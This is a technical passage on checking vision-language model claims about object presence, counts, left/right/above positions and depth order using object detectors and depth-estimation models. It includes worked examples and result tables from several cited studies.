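Suppose a second detector with the same error rates also checks the 1,000 mentions in the illustration. The program labels an object hallucinated only if neither detector finds it, accepts it if both do, and leaves it undecided if they disagree.

If the errors are independent, both detectors miss a present object 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which is 8 of the 800. Both correctly find nothing for 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% of the absent objects, or about 145 of the 200. The program flags about 153 mentions as hallucinated, and 95% of these flags are correct. But it leaves 195 mentions undecided, of which 51 are hallucinated.

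Independence does most of the work here. Let m be the miss rate and φ the correlation between the two detectors' misses, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Then

P(both miss) = m² + φ · m(1 − m).

The same formula gives the chance that both raise a false alarm. The table applies one value of φ to both kinds of error.

| | Accusations | Share that are right | Undecided | Hallucinations accepted |
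|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 250 | 68% | 0 | 30 |
| Two, φ = 0 | 153 | 95% | 195 | 5 |
| Two, φ = 0.2 | 172 | 87% | 156 | 10 |
| Two, φ = 0.5 | 201 | 78% | 98 | 17 |
| Two, φ = 1 | 250 | 68% | 0 | 30 |

At φ = 0.5, the second detector has lost more than half its benefit. The detectors also disagree less, so anyone who looks only at the number of undecided mentions would think the check had improved.

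Some correlation between the detectors' errors is likely. Liu and colleagues' comparison shows that versions of GLIP and Grounding DINO were trained on the same three datasets, and that OWL-ViT was trained on one of them, Objects365. Some objects are also hard for any detector to find, such as a fork mostly hidden under a napkin. The value of φ has to be measured by running both detectors on the same labelled claims, because it can't be calculated from their separate accuracies.

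### Asking one detector four times

Ren and colleagues' method, Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification (SSAV), checks whether a single detector, OWL-ViT, gives consistent results when the prompt is worded differently. They developed it because these models are sensitive to wording. In the street-scene experiment, for instance, results varied even between generic prompts with similar meanings. Ren and colleagues argue that if a bench is really there, different wordings should lead the detector to the same part of the image.

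For each object, SSAV sends four separate queries: "bench", "a photo of bench", "an image containing bench" and "bench in the scene". It averages the best score from each query to get the semantic score, S_sem. It then compares the four best boxes and links any two whose intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. The largest linked group provides the spatial score:

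S_spa = ρ × u × d

- ρ is the share of the four queries whose boxes are in the group.
- u is the average IoU between the boxes in the group, or 0.25 if there is only one.
- d measures how far each query's best box outscores its second-best, averaged over the group. It is 0.5 if the two are tied and approaches 1 as the lead grows.

The final score is the geometric mean, √(S_sem × S_spa). As another illustration, suppose S_sem is 0.5. If three of the four boxes overlap, with u = 0.8 and d = 0.7, then S_spa is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the final score is 0.46. If the four boxes are scattered and the best ones have no lead, S_spa is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.03 and the final score drops to about 0.13.

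For a yes/no question, SSAV adjusts the VLM's own preference for "yes" over "no":

new margin = old margin + λ(S − τ)

Here S is the final score, τ is a threshold and λ sets the detector's influence. SSAV removes objects from a caption if their score is below a separate threshold. Ren and colleagues tested SSAV on three VLMs. The POPE figures are accuracies averaged over three image sources.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | mPLUG-Owl2 | MiniGPT-4 (13B) |
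|---|---|---|---|
| POPE random | 90.3 → 88.5 | 80.3 → 88.1 | 76.1 → 85.8 |
| POPE popular | 84.8 → 86.6 | 71.8 → 84.6 | 70.5 → 83.7 |
| POPE adversarial | 79.9 → 83.1 | 67.8 → 80.8 | 64.8 → 77.2 |
| MME existence | 190 → 195 | 175 → 180 | 135 → 195 |
| CHAIRs (lower is better) | 49.4 → 32.8 | 60.0 → 36.0 | 32.0 → 19.4 |
| CHAIRi (lower is better) | 13.8 → 8.2 | 17.3 → 10.1 | 9.2 → 6.0 |

The weaker models improve the most. LLaVA-1.5, the best of the three without SSAV, loses accuracy on random objects, probably because SSAV changes some correct "yes" answers to "no". Its F1 on popular objects barely changes (85.62 to 85.66). Each five-point gain on MME corresponds to a single question.

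Much of the improvement comes from one plain query to the detector, without checking whether boxes agree. On the adversarial questions about images from GQA, one of the three sources, LLaVA-1.5 scored 77.7% alone and 80.2% with that query. Averaging the four prompts gave 80.5%, and the full method gave 82.0%, so most of the remaining gain comes from comparing the boxes.

Comparing boxes matters less for captions. Averaging the prompts alone reduced CHAIRs to 33.0% and CHAIRi to 8.8%, compared with 32.8% and 8.2% for the full method. Ren and colleagues also tried deleting the same number of objects at random, without checking the image. This reduced CHAIRs from 49.4% to 43.4%, more than a third of the reduction from the full method.

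SSAV combines its two scores with a geometric mean, and it scores a randomly chosen real object higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one 84.6% of the time. Taking the lower of the two scores, or their harmonic mean, works equally well. The ordinary average reaches 81.2%, because a high semantic score can then make up for scattered boxes.

The strength λ needs more careful tuning. Ren and colleagues set it to 3 for LLaVA-1.5, 1 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 8 for MiniGPT-4. On the GQA questions, a λ of 2 corrected 240 of LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers and made 109 correct ones wrong. Raising λ to 5 reduced the net gain from 131 answers to 86, and the share of present objects that received a "yes" from 84.9% to 72.1%.

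Using four prompts added only 16% to the time LLaVA-1.5 took to write its captions, but all four go to the same detector, OWL-ViT. If OWL-ViT mistakes a muffin for a dog, all four wordings may lead to the same muffin, and their agreement will make the false detection look more certain. Repeated objects cause the opposite error. In a flock of sheep, each wording may pick out a different animal, which lowers the spatial score even though the sheep are in the image.

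SSAV also deletes mentions of objects that are in the image. LLaVA-1.5's captions for 500 images contained 373 clearly hallucinated objects and 38 ambiguous ones, but SSAV rejected 464, so at least 53 of the objects it rejected were in the image.

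## Checking counts and left, right, above and below from detected boxes

Checking "there are five dancers" is harder for a detector than checking "there is a dancer". One good box is enough to show that a dancer is present, but a correct count needs exactly one box for each dancer and none for anything else. If a detector finds each object with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finds every object 81% of the time when there are two, 59% when there are five and 35% when there are ten.

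### How boxes become a number

The program drops boxes that score below a threshold, removes duplicates, counts the remaining boxes and compares the total with the claim. The comparison depends on the claim's wording. Four boxes contradict both "five dancers" and "at least five dancers", while six boxes contradict only "five dancers".

A confidence threshold that works for checking that an object is present may be too low for counting. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) used a detector to test whether image generators follow their prompts. It accepted objects scoring above 0.3 when checking presence, but at that setting the detector drew extra boxes in images with several objects of the same kind. Raising the threshold to 0.9 for counts increased agreement with human annotators from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The prompts asked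 for only two to four objects, and two thirds of the images in the human study were generated, so 0.9 may be wrong for a photograph of a crowd.

The usual way to remove duplicates is non-maximum suppression. The program keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box for the same noun whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats this with the next box. Ghosh and colleagues tried this and found that it did not improve agreement with people.

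Suppose five dancers rehearse in front of a mirror, and two stand so close together that they overlap in the photograph.

| What the detector returns | Count | "Five dancers" (true) | "Six dancers" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box per dancer | 5 | Accepted | Rejected |
| One box around the overlapping pair | 4 | Rejected | Rejected |
| An extra box around a reflection | 6 | Rejected | Accepted |
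| An extra box around one dancer's upper body | 6 | Rejected | Accepted |
| A merged pair and a boxed reflection | 5 | Accepted | Rejected |

In the last row the two errors cancel out, so the verdict is right even though the boxes are wrong.

Non-maximum suppression may not remove the duplicate. Suppose the box around the whole dancer is 100 pixels wide and 300 high, and the upper-body box inside it is 100 by 140. Their IoU is 14,000 ÷ 30,000 = 0.47. The two overlapping dancers also have boxes of 100 by 300, one shifted 30 pixels to the side, so their IoU is 21,000 ÷ 39,000 = 0.54. With an IoU limit of 0.5, the program keeps the duplicate and deletes the box of one of the two dancers. No other limit would remove the duplicate and keep both dancers, because the two dancers' boxes have a higher IoU than the whole-body and upper-body boxes. The program also keeps the reflection's box at any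 limit if it does not overlap the dancer's.

Ghosh and colleagues found merged boxes when objects of the same kind overlapped. *NumBench* (2026), another test of image generators, reports that detectors find fewer objects, and give them lower scores, as the objects become smaller and more crowded. People also disagree more about how many objects these images contain, so the correct count becomes less certain. Replacing NumBench's group of detectors with any single detector changed the benchmark's overall score by at least 0.10.

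A count that the detector rejects needs to be checked again. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 41 generated images that GenEval's detector had failed for a wrong count, and GPT-5.5 judged 35 of them correct. In one, the detector had found two apples where the prompt specified three. GPT-5.5 can also miscount. The audit covered only images the detector had failed, so it does not measure how often the detector accepts a wrong count.

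### GroundCount

*GroundCount* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives VLMs an object detector's results before they answer counting questions. The detector, YOLOv13x, recognizes a fixed set of object categories. A program keeps boxes with a confidence score of at least 0.5 and writes a line for each, such as "bowl 2 middle-left: 0.82", where "middle-left" is a region in a three-by-three grid and 0.82 is the confidence score. The program adds these lines to the question, and the VLM answers using both the list and the image.

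Chen and colleagues tested five small VLMs on the counting questions in PhD, a benchmark of yes/no questions such as "Are there 2 bowls in the image?"

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with detections |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| R-4B | 73.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 69.4% | 75.6% |
| Molmo2-4B | 67.4% | 74.9% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 64.0% | 62.5% |
| YOLOv13x, without a VLM | 72.8% | – |

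Ovis2.5-2B had the best result, 81.3%, a gain of 6.6 points. Its answer time also fell from 10.0 seconds to 7.8 because it spent less time rechecking the image. InternVL3.5-1B got worse, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the list disrupted the way it reviews its own reasoning. They also trained versions of Ovis2.5-2B that received the detector's internal features. The best of these reached 78.0%, so the plain text list worked better.

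Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced accuracy for every VLM, by 1.3 to 16.9 points. Ovis2.5-2B fell 15.0 points to 66.3%, well below its accuracy without any detections. Four of the five VLMs did better when Chen and colleagues removed the confidence scores from the list, so the scores did not help the VLMs discount bad boxes.

But a high threshold also causes errors. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the detector listed one skateboard and left out two others because their scores were too low. A checker using that list would wrongly reject the claim "there are three skateboards". A more cautious checker could count at both a high and a low threshold and reject only numbers outside the range between the two counts. With a range of one to three here, it would reject "five skateboards" and leave "three skateboards" undecided.

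GroundCount is only indirect evidence for checking an answer afterwards, because its VLMs could use the image to correct the list, while a checker that compares numbers has only the boxes. The detector's own accuracy of 72.8% is a better guide to how such a checker would perform. When the VLM and the detector disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Ovis2.5-2B is more accurate than the detector, so it must be right in more than half of their disagreements, and always using the detector's answer would lower accuracy from 74.7% to 72.8%. For Qwen3-VL-2B, doing so would raise accuracy from 69.4% to 72.8%. The combined score of 81.3% suggests that the VLM and the detector make partly different mistakes, but a checker can only benefit from this if it has some way to tell which answer to use.

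### Rules for positions

To check positions, a program compares the centres of two boxes. It measures x from the left edge of the image and y from the top, as fractions of the image's width and height. Patil and colleagues use these rules:

A is left of B if x_A < x_B − T

A is above B if y_A < y_B − T

A is on or inside B if A's box lies within B's box, with a 5% tolerance

The margin T, which they set at 0.08, prevents a verdict when the centres are nearly aligned. The illustrative examples below use a tolerance of 5% of the image's height.

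| Claim | Measurements | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is left of the table | Centres at x = 0.30 and 0.62; 0.30 is less than 0.54 | Supported |
| The cup is left of the plate | Centres at x = 0.48 and 0.53; 0.48 is not less than 0.45 | None |
| The lamp is above the desk | Centres at y = 0.25 and 0.60; 0.25 is less than 0.52 | Supported |
| The clock is above the shelf | Centres at y = 0.40 and 0.45; 0.40 is not less than 0.37 | None |
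| The cat is on the sofa | The cat's box extends 0.02 below the sofa's and is inside it on the other three sides | Consistent with the claim |

For the cup and the plate, the opposite claim also fails, because 0.53 is not less than 0.40. The program should report no verdict instead of treating the failed test as proof that the cup is on the right.

A fixed margin does not account for the size of the objects. Ghosh and colleagues get the margin by multiplying the sum of the two boxes' widths by 0.1, the factor that gave the best agreement with people. Two cups, each 0.03 wide, would then need centres only 0.006 apart for a verdict, so cups centred at 0.48 and 0.53 would get one. Two sofas, each 0.50 wide, would need centres 0.10 apart. If their centres were 0.09 apart, the check would place one left of the other with the fixed margin but give no verdict with the scaled margin.

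*Trace, Verify, and Correct* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses similar rules to check statements in a VLM's reasoning, and labels each one supported, contradicted or inconclusive. It treats a claim about position as contradicted if the detector reliably shows that one of the objects is absent. When a claim is contradicted this way, the opposite claim may also be false. If there is no dog, "the dog is left of the table" and "the dog is right of the table" are both false.

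People checked 291 of these verdicts, which also covered presence and depth. The program agreed with them on about 95%, but its F1 for contradicted statements was only 58.8 on each of the two datasets. That F1 corresponds to five correctly identified contradictions per dataset and seven that the program missed or reported wrongly. Overall agreement is high mainly because most of the statements were true, so a checker meant to find errors needs a separate score for false statements.

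### Where box centres mislead

The centre of a long object may be far from the part that matters. Suppose a table runs from x = 0.10 to x = 0.90, so its centre is at 0.50. With T = 0.08, a person standing behind it at 0.40 counts as left of the table, although the table extends well past them on both sides. Requiring that the boxes not overlap horizontally would prevent this result but leave more claims undecided.

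"Above" has a similar problem because height in an image differs from height in the room. A chair at the back of a room usually appears higher in the image than a rug near the camera, so the rule may place the chair above the rug even though both are on the floor.

The containment rule cannot distinguish "on" from "in front of". A cat on a sofa and a cat on the floor in front of it can have the same box inside the sofa's box. Patil and colleagues therefore treat "on" and "under" like "behind", and do not let box geometry alone overturn claims that use these words. Distinguishing these cases requires information about depth or contact.

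When an image contains several objects of the same kind, the detector's highest-scoring one may not be the one in the caption. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) found this problem while using box centres to label images for a retrieval test. "The chair" was ambiguous in rooms with several chairs, and a person only 32 pixels in size counted as "a person to the left of a bus".

How to check a caption depends on whether it says "a" or "the". "A chair is left of the table" is true if any chair is on the left, so the program can test every chair. But each additional box, including a false one, makes a wrong claim more likely to pass. "The chair is left of the table" refers to one particular chair, and if there are chairs on both sides, the program needs another detail, such as the chair's colour, to identify it.

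Yang and colleagues use the gap between the detector's two best scores to recognise unclear cases. Their measure is

R = min(σ(s₁), σ(s₁ − s₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the best and second-best scores and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two chairs have equal scores, σ(0) = 0.5, so R cannot exceed 0.5. The program combines R with its confidence that the object exists and, for depth claims, with the quality of the depth measurement. It gives a verdict on a position only if the result is at least 0.75 for both objects. Of these three parts, removing R did the most harm. A large gap still does not prove that the detector chose the right chair, because the most visible chair may not be the one in the caption.

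**Frames of reference.** If a man faces the camera, his left is on the viewer's right. Comparing box centres gives left and right from the viewer's perspective, so a program that checks "the cup is on his left" by testing whether the cup's box is left of the man's will reject a true claim.

*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a ball, a car and a woman. The ball can correctly be described as behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of the car from the woman's, and to the right of the car from the car's own. English speakers prefer the camera's viewpoint when the sentence does not specify one, so the box rule is a reasonable default for "left of the car" but not for "on the car's left side".

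The default also depends on the language. According to Lee and colleagues, English speakers reverse only front and back when they describe a position relative to an object with no front of its own, such as a ball. Tamil speakers rotate their own directions by 180 degrees, which also swaps left and right. A checker that works for English captions could therefore reject a correct Tamil one.

To check "his left", a program has to determine which way the man is facing. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) uses a depth estimator, two vision models to locate objects, and the VLM Qwen3.6-27B to judge orientation. This evaluator agreed with human labels 87.1% of the time in a check covering 120 prompt pairs. But because a VLM judges orientation, that part of the check is not independent of the kind of model being tested. Without an orientation check, the program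 should leave claims such as "his left" undecided.

### Predicting when a spatial answer is right

In *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning*, Imran and Lee (2026) used detected boxes to decide which of a VLM's spatial answers to accept. They tested two older models: BLIP-2, which writes an answer, and CLIP, which selects the relation whose description best matches the image. The images came from Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), a benchmark that pairs photographs with true or false statements about position. They used 705 examples for training and tuning and 312 for testing.

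The system asks the VLM where one object is relative to another, then uses Grounding DINO to locate both. It compares the horizontal and vertical distances between their centres and uses the larger one to choose left, right, above or below. The agreement between this direction and the VLM's answer gives a geometry score:

α = 0.2 if the directions contradict each other

α = 0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, d/100) if they match

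Here d is the distance between the centres along the chosen axis. A match with d = 60 scores 0.8, and one with d = 100 or more scores 1. The system lowers the score if the detection confidence for the objects is low.

The geometry score is one of four inputs to XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The other three are how little the two boxes overlap (1 − IoU), the average detection score, and the VLM's confidence. XGBoost learns from the training examples to estimate the probability that the VLM is right. The system accepts the answer if this probability is high enough and otherwise abstains, which could mean passing the question to a person.

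The table shows how well three kinds of confidence score separate right answers from wrong ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Confidence score | BLIP-2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry alone | 0.493 | 0.509 |
| The VLM's stated confidence and consistency over five prompts | 0.503 | 0.502 |
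| All four inputs combined | 0.674 | 0.583 |

The combined score is better than guessing but far from reliable, especially for CLIP. When Imran and Lee removed one input at a time for BLIP-2, the AUROC fell to 0.503 without geometry, 0.612 without the overlap measure and 0.641 without the detection score, but only to 0.668 without BLIP-2's own confidence. Geometry was therefore necessary but not useful alone, because its value depended on the other inputs, such as whether the boxes overlapped.

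Without abstention, BLIP-2 was right on 51.6% of the test examples. Accepting fewer answers raised its accuracy:

| Target accuracy | Answers accepted | Share accepted | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 193 of 312 | 61.9% | 69.5% |
| 70% | 74 of 312 | 23.7% | 76.8% |
| 80% | 38 of 312 | 12.2% | 84.3% |

Geometry alone could accept only 27.6% of BLIP-2's answers at the 60% target. For CLIP at the same target, the combined score accepted 54.5% and geometry alone accepted 4.2%.

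The exact accuracies should be treated with caution. A system that accepts as many answers as it can while keeping accuracy at 60% should end up close to 60%, not at 69.5%. The abstract also reports a precision of 78.3% with 68.2% of the relations kept, which is better on both measures than the first row of the table. The size of the trade-off is less certain than its direction, which is that reaching high accuracy meant leaving most questions unanswered.

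Geometry may have done so poorly alone partly because of how the VLM's answers were scored. When the benchmark's statement is false, Imran and Lee count any answer incompatible with it as correct. In one example, the false statement was that a bed was below a suitcase, and BLIP-2 received credit for answering "left", whether or not the bed was on the left. Boxes showing the bed on the right would have contradicted an answer that counted as correct.

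Choosing only one direction can also cause errors. In another example, a cat was above a toilet, but BLIP-2 answered "left" and the boxes gave "right". The system correctly rated BLIP-2's answer as unreliable, with a score of 0.08. But a checker that used only the boxes' answer, "right", to test the statement "the cat is above the toilet" would have wrongly rejected it. Testing the horizontal and vertical positions separately avoids this error, because the cat can be both above the toilet and to its right.

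## Checking depth order and distance with depth-estimation models

A program checks claims such as "in front of", "behind" or "two metres away" by running a monocular depth model and reading the predicted depths where the detector found the objects.

### Relative and metric depth

What sets relative depth apart from metric depth, according to *ZipDepth* (2026), is an unknown scale and shift. Many relative models, including Depth Anything V2, output disparity, which is higher for nearer points. For a point at depth Z, the output is roughly

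q = a/Z + b,

where a is a positive scale and b is a shift. Both are unknown and can change from one image to the next.

Suppose a relative-depth model outputs a/distance + b, where the scale a and shift b are unknown, and a dog is 2 m from the camera and a chair is 4 m away. With a = 1 and b = 0, the model outputs 0.50 for the dog and 0.25 for the chair. With a = 2 and b = 1, it outputs 2.0 and 1.5. The dog has the higher value for any positive a, so relative depth can show which of the two is nearer. But the ratio between the values falls from 2 to 1.33, so the output does not show that the chair is twice as far away, and it does not give either distance in metres. If only the scale is unknown, the ratio is reliable too.

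A metric model also has to estimate scale, and the image may contain little evidence of it. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a blank wall, where the wall could be 1 m or 5 m away.

### What metric models assume about the camera

An object's size in a photograph depends on the camera as well as on distance. An object of height S at depth Z is fS/Z pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels. A dog half a metre tall is 250 pixels tall at 2 m with f = 1000, and also at 4 m with f = 2000. A metric depth model must therefore be given the focal length or estimate it.

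Jiang and colleagues compared 11 model designs, of which four require the true focal length and seven can work without it. Some predict depth as if every photograph came from the same standard camera, then convert the result. Others predict a 3D shape and then solve for the focal length, while still others give the network each pixel's viewing direction.

Apple's Depth Pro 2 (Hu, Mihajlovic et al., 2026) predicts inverse depth normalized by the focal length. Depth is therefore proportional to the focal length, so a focal length that is 20% too large makes every depth 20% too large. The system uses the focal length in the photograph's metadata if there is one, and otherwise estimates it with a separate network. That estimate was within 25% of the true value for 88.6% of images, averaged over six datasets, compared with 71.7% for the original Depth Pro and between 45.5% and 57.8% for five other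 methods.

Resizing an image also changes its focal length in pixels. Halving the width and height halves f, so a checker that shrinks a photograph but keeps the old value will get distances wrong even if the metadata was correct.

### How accurate the models are

The usual measure, δ₁, is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the measured depth. The figures below are percentages from Hu and colleagues' comparison. Each cell gives the result with the true focal length, then the result with the model's own estimate.

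| Model | iBims-1 (rooms) | ETH3D (indoor and outdoor) | HAMMER (tabletops) | KITTI (streets) | DIODE (indoor and outdoor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro 2-H+ | 94.4 / 86.6 | 97.8 / 91.8 | 89.4 / 86.3 | 98.2 / 87.9 | 74.2 / 69.2 |
| UniK3D-L | 95.3 / 94.4 | 92.0 / 84.9 | 58.1 / 61.1 | 98.0 / 97.0 | 72.2 / 67.6 |
| UniDepthV2-L | 94.5 / 94.6 | 87.5 / 73.9 | 48.0 / 41.3 | 97.4 / 97.6 | 62.6 / 54.3 |
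| MoGe-2-L | 89.0 / 77.8 | 92.1 / 90.9 | 75.3 / 66.9 | 91.5 / 42.7 | 67.2 / 51.3 |
| MoGe-3-G | 92.0 / 72.8 | 90.3 / 80.3 | 67.1 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 56.0 | 65.7 / 50.9 |

In a comparison run by its own developers, Depth Pro 2 had the best average rank across 11 datasets. On some datasets, knowing the focal length matters more than the choice of model. On KITTI, MoGe-2 drops from 91.5% to 42.7% when it has to estimate the focal length, while UniK3D loses one percentage point.

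A model can have good average accuracy and still get nearly every distance wrong in some photographs. Jiang and colleagues counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. They tested 11 model designs, not including Depth Pro 2, on 4,406 images of everyday scenes, and ran seven of the designs both with and without the true focal length. Failure rates ranged from 7.7% to 44.0%, and the lowest rate without the true focal length was 11.2%.

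In 78.8% of the failures, multiplying the whole depth map by a single number brought at least 90% of the pixels within the limit. In these cases, the model got the shape of the scene right and only its scale wrong. This is good evidence that a model can often place objects in the correct depth order even when its distances in metres are too inaccurate to use.

Pixel accuracy is a weaker measure of depth order than it seems. If two objects are 2.0 m and 2.4 m away and the model swaps their depths, every pixel is still within a factor of 1.25 of its true depth, but the order is wrong. In *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown*, Vo, Dao and colleagues (2026) tested order directly by using Depth Anything V2 on 1,200 two-choice questions about depth and distance from the CV-Bench benchmark. The order it gave was wrong for 17.6% of them. Some of that error may come from the distance questions, since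 comparing two depths may not be a suitable way to answer them.

### From a depth map to a verdict

To check "the dog is in front of the chair", the program gets a box for each object from the detector. It may then use a segmentation model to get a mask, which marks the object's pixels. It then pools the depths inside each box or mask, reducing them to one value per object, and compares the two values.

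A box usually contains background as well, which can reverse the result of the check. Suppose a chair with an open frame stands 2.0 m away and fills 40% of its box. A dog lies behind it at 2.6 m and fills 80% of its box. The rest of each box shows a wall at 4.0 m.

| Pooling method | Chair | Dog | Nearer object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean in the box | 3.2 m | 2.9 m | Dog (wrong) |
| Median in the box | 4.0 m | 2.6 m | Dog (wrong) |
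| 25th percentile in the box | 2.0 m | 2.6 m | Chair |
| Median in the mask | 2.0 m | 2.6 m | Chair |

With either of the first two methods, the program would accept the false claim that the dog is in front. The median is usually more robust because a few stray pixels barely move it, but here most of the chair's box is wall, so the median falls on the wall. A low percentile helps only if nothing stands in front of the object. If a table leg at 1.2 m covers 30% of the dog's box, the dog's 25th percentile becomes 1.2 m and the result is wrong again. A good mask avoids both problems, but producing it requires another model, which can also make mistakes.

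Vo and colleagues measured the effect of poor boxes while testing a method that averages the depth inside each box to give a VLM a hint about depth order. With the benchmark's own boxes, the hint raised the VLM's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on 600 questions. Randomly changing the boxes by up to 20% reduced the gain to 2.2 points. At 30%, the boxes included so much background or so many neighbouring objects that the VLM did 1.8 points worse than with no hint.

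**The margin.** When two depths are close, the program should give no verdict. For metric depth, or relative depth with only an unknown scale, it can test a ratio:

A is nearer than B if Z_A < Z_B ÷ (1 + m)

With m = 0.1, the program counts the chair at 2.0 m as nearer than the dog at 2.6 m, because 2.0 is less than 2.6 / 1.1 ≈ 2.36. It would leave the order of the chair and an object at 2.1 m undecided. Multiplying both depths by the same number does not change the result, so the test works even if the scale is unknown. If the shift is also unknown, the ratio of the depths is not meaningful, and the program can instead divide the difference in disparity by the spread of disparities across the image. The margin for either test needs tuning on labelled claims, since a wider margin leaves more claims undecided.

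An object can be nearer than another without being in front of it. A dog on the far left of a photograph may be nearer than a chair on the far right, but few people would say it is in front of the chair. Requiring the two boxes to overlap horizontally excludes this case. For large objects, the program should compare ranges of depth instead of medians. If a table extends from 1.5 m to 3.5 m, its median depth is little help in deciding whether a person at 2.4 m is in front of it.

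### Measuring distances in metres

Metric depth is enough to check roughly how far an object is from the camera. To check the distance between two objects, the program also needs their sideways positions, which it gets by back-projection, the conversion of a pixel and its depth into a point in space:

X = (u − c)Z/f

Here u is the pixel's horizontal position and c is the horizontal position of the optical centre, usually near the middle of the image. X is the distance to the right of the camera's axis, so it is negative on the left. The same formula with vertical positions gives the height.

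Suppose f = 1000 pixels and c = 640.

| | u | Z | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 440 | 2 m | (440 − 640) × 2 ÷ 1000 = −0.4 m |
| Chair | 940 | 3 m | (940 − 640) × 3 ÷ 1000 = 0.9 m |

The objects are 1.3 m apart sideways and 1 m apart in depth. If they are at the same height, the distance between them is

√(1.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.64 m.

If the model's depth scale is 20% too large, the depths become 2.4 m and 3.6 m and the sideways positions become −0.48 m and 1.08 m. The computed distance is then 1.97 m, so the program would accept the false claim that the dog and the chair are two metres apart. The dog is still nearer than the chair, so the verdict on their order is unchanged.

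An error in the focal length has a smaller effect here. If f is 20% too large and the model's depth is proportional to it, the depths again become 2.4 m and 3.6 m. But X is divided by the same f, so the error cancels and the sideways positions stay at −0.4 m and 0.9 m. The distance is then 1.77 m.

A checker can allow for scale error by giving a range. If the scale could be off by a factor of 1.25 in either direction, a measured 1.64 m is consistent with true distances from 1.31 m to 2.05 m. The checker would then reject "three metres apart" and leave "two metres apart" undecided. One reliable length in the scene can narrow the range, as Jiang and colleagues point out. If a door is known to be 2.0 m high but measures 2.4 m, the program can divide every distance by 1.2. The correction is only as accurate as the known length, and using a typical door height adds the assumption that this door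 is typical.

Z is the depth along the camera's axis, so the chair is at a depth of 3 m but √(0.9² + 3²) ≈ 3.13 m from the camera in a straight line. The depth map shows only visible surfaces, and someone who says two sofas are "a metre apart" probably means the gap between their nearest edges, so the points in the example suit small objects better than sofas.

Robotics systems also use back-projection. *VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) converts pixels to 3D points with known camera parameters, but gives the result to a trained model that scores a robot's possible actions, not to a rule that tests a sentence.

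### Stating the depth order or showing a depth picture

A system could give a VLM the depth map as a picture. The VLM would then have to match the picture to the photograph, interpret its colours and identify the relevant regions. Vo and colleagues compared this with Depth-Ordinal Prompting (DOP), which does these steps in a program. DOP averages the estimated depth in the box of each object in the question, orders the objects by depth, and adds a sentence such as "the chair appears closer than the table" to the prompt. The VLM receives the photograph and the sentence but no depth picture, and needs no extra training.

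The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on CV-Bench and on EmbSpatial, which has 1,206 four-choice questions about the nearest or farthest object.

| Depth information added to the photograph | EmbSpatial | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 92.8% |
| Depth picture as a second image | 69.4% | 92.1% |
| Depth values as numbers | 53.8% | 83.9% |
| Captions describing layers of depth (ByDeWay) | 73.0% | 93.5% |
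| One sentence giving the order (DOP) | 73.9% | 93.7% |

The short sentence did best, although its lead over ByDeWay on EmbSpatial was not statistically significant. Raw numbers did by far the worst, so text helps only when the program has already made the comparison. Adding the picture beside the photograph made almost no difference on these two tests, but replacing the photograph with the picture lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 70.1% on CV-Bench and from 69.3% to 52.9% on EmbSpatial.

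Picture quality also mattered. On 5,669 pairs of regions in indoor photographs from the NYU dataset, replacing the photograph with a depth picture from a sensor raised accuracy from 75.5% to 89.8%. DOP reached 97.2% using only estimated depth. It also improved the accuracy of five older VLMs by 40 to 56 points on the same pairs and by 21 to 27 points on EmbSpatial.

Vo and colleagues also added depth information to tasks that did not require it. On AMBER, the sentence lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and the picture by 4.3. In captions, the sentence reduced CHAIRs from 11.2% to 6.6%, while the picture raised it to 40.0%. Since CHAIR depends on how much a model writes, part of that difference could come from caption length.

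DOP supplies its depth-order sentence before the VLM answers and doesn't check the answer afterwards, so the VLM can ignore the sentence. On the CV-Bench questions for which the estimated depth order was wrong, Qwen3-VL still answered 84.4% correctly, only 5.7 points less than without the sentence. On BLINK, where the questions are about marked points instead of whole objects, the estimated order was right only 58% of the time, and DOP lowered accuracy by 22.6 points.

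If a checker had rejected every Qwen3-VL answer on CV-Bench that contradicted the same depth order, about three in four rejections would have been mistakes. The depth order was right for 82.4% of the 1,200 questions, while Qwen3-VL alone was right for 92.8%. The reported accuracies imply that the two gave different answers to about 256 questions and that the depth order was right on only about 65 of them.

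For the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, replacing the VLM's answers with the depth order would have helped more than giving it the depth order. The model scored 48.1% on the same questions alone and 54.0% with DOP, while the depth order itself was 82.4% accurate. In both cases the program used boxes from the benchmark, so a system that relies on a detector would also have localization errors. Depth models can also contribute to training signals, as in SpatialReasoner-R1's depth-guided score and SCOUT's depth reward.

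### Glass and mirrors

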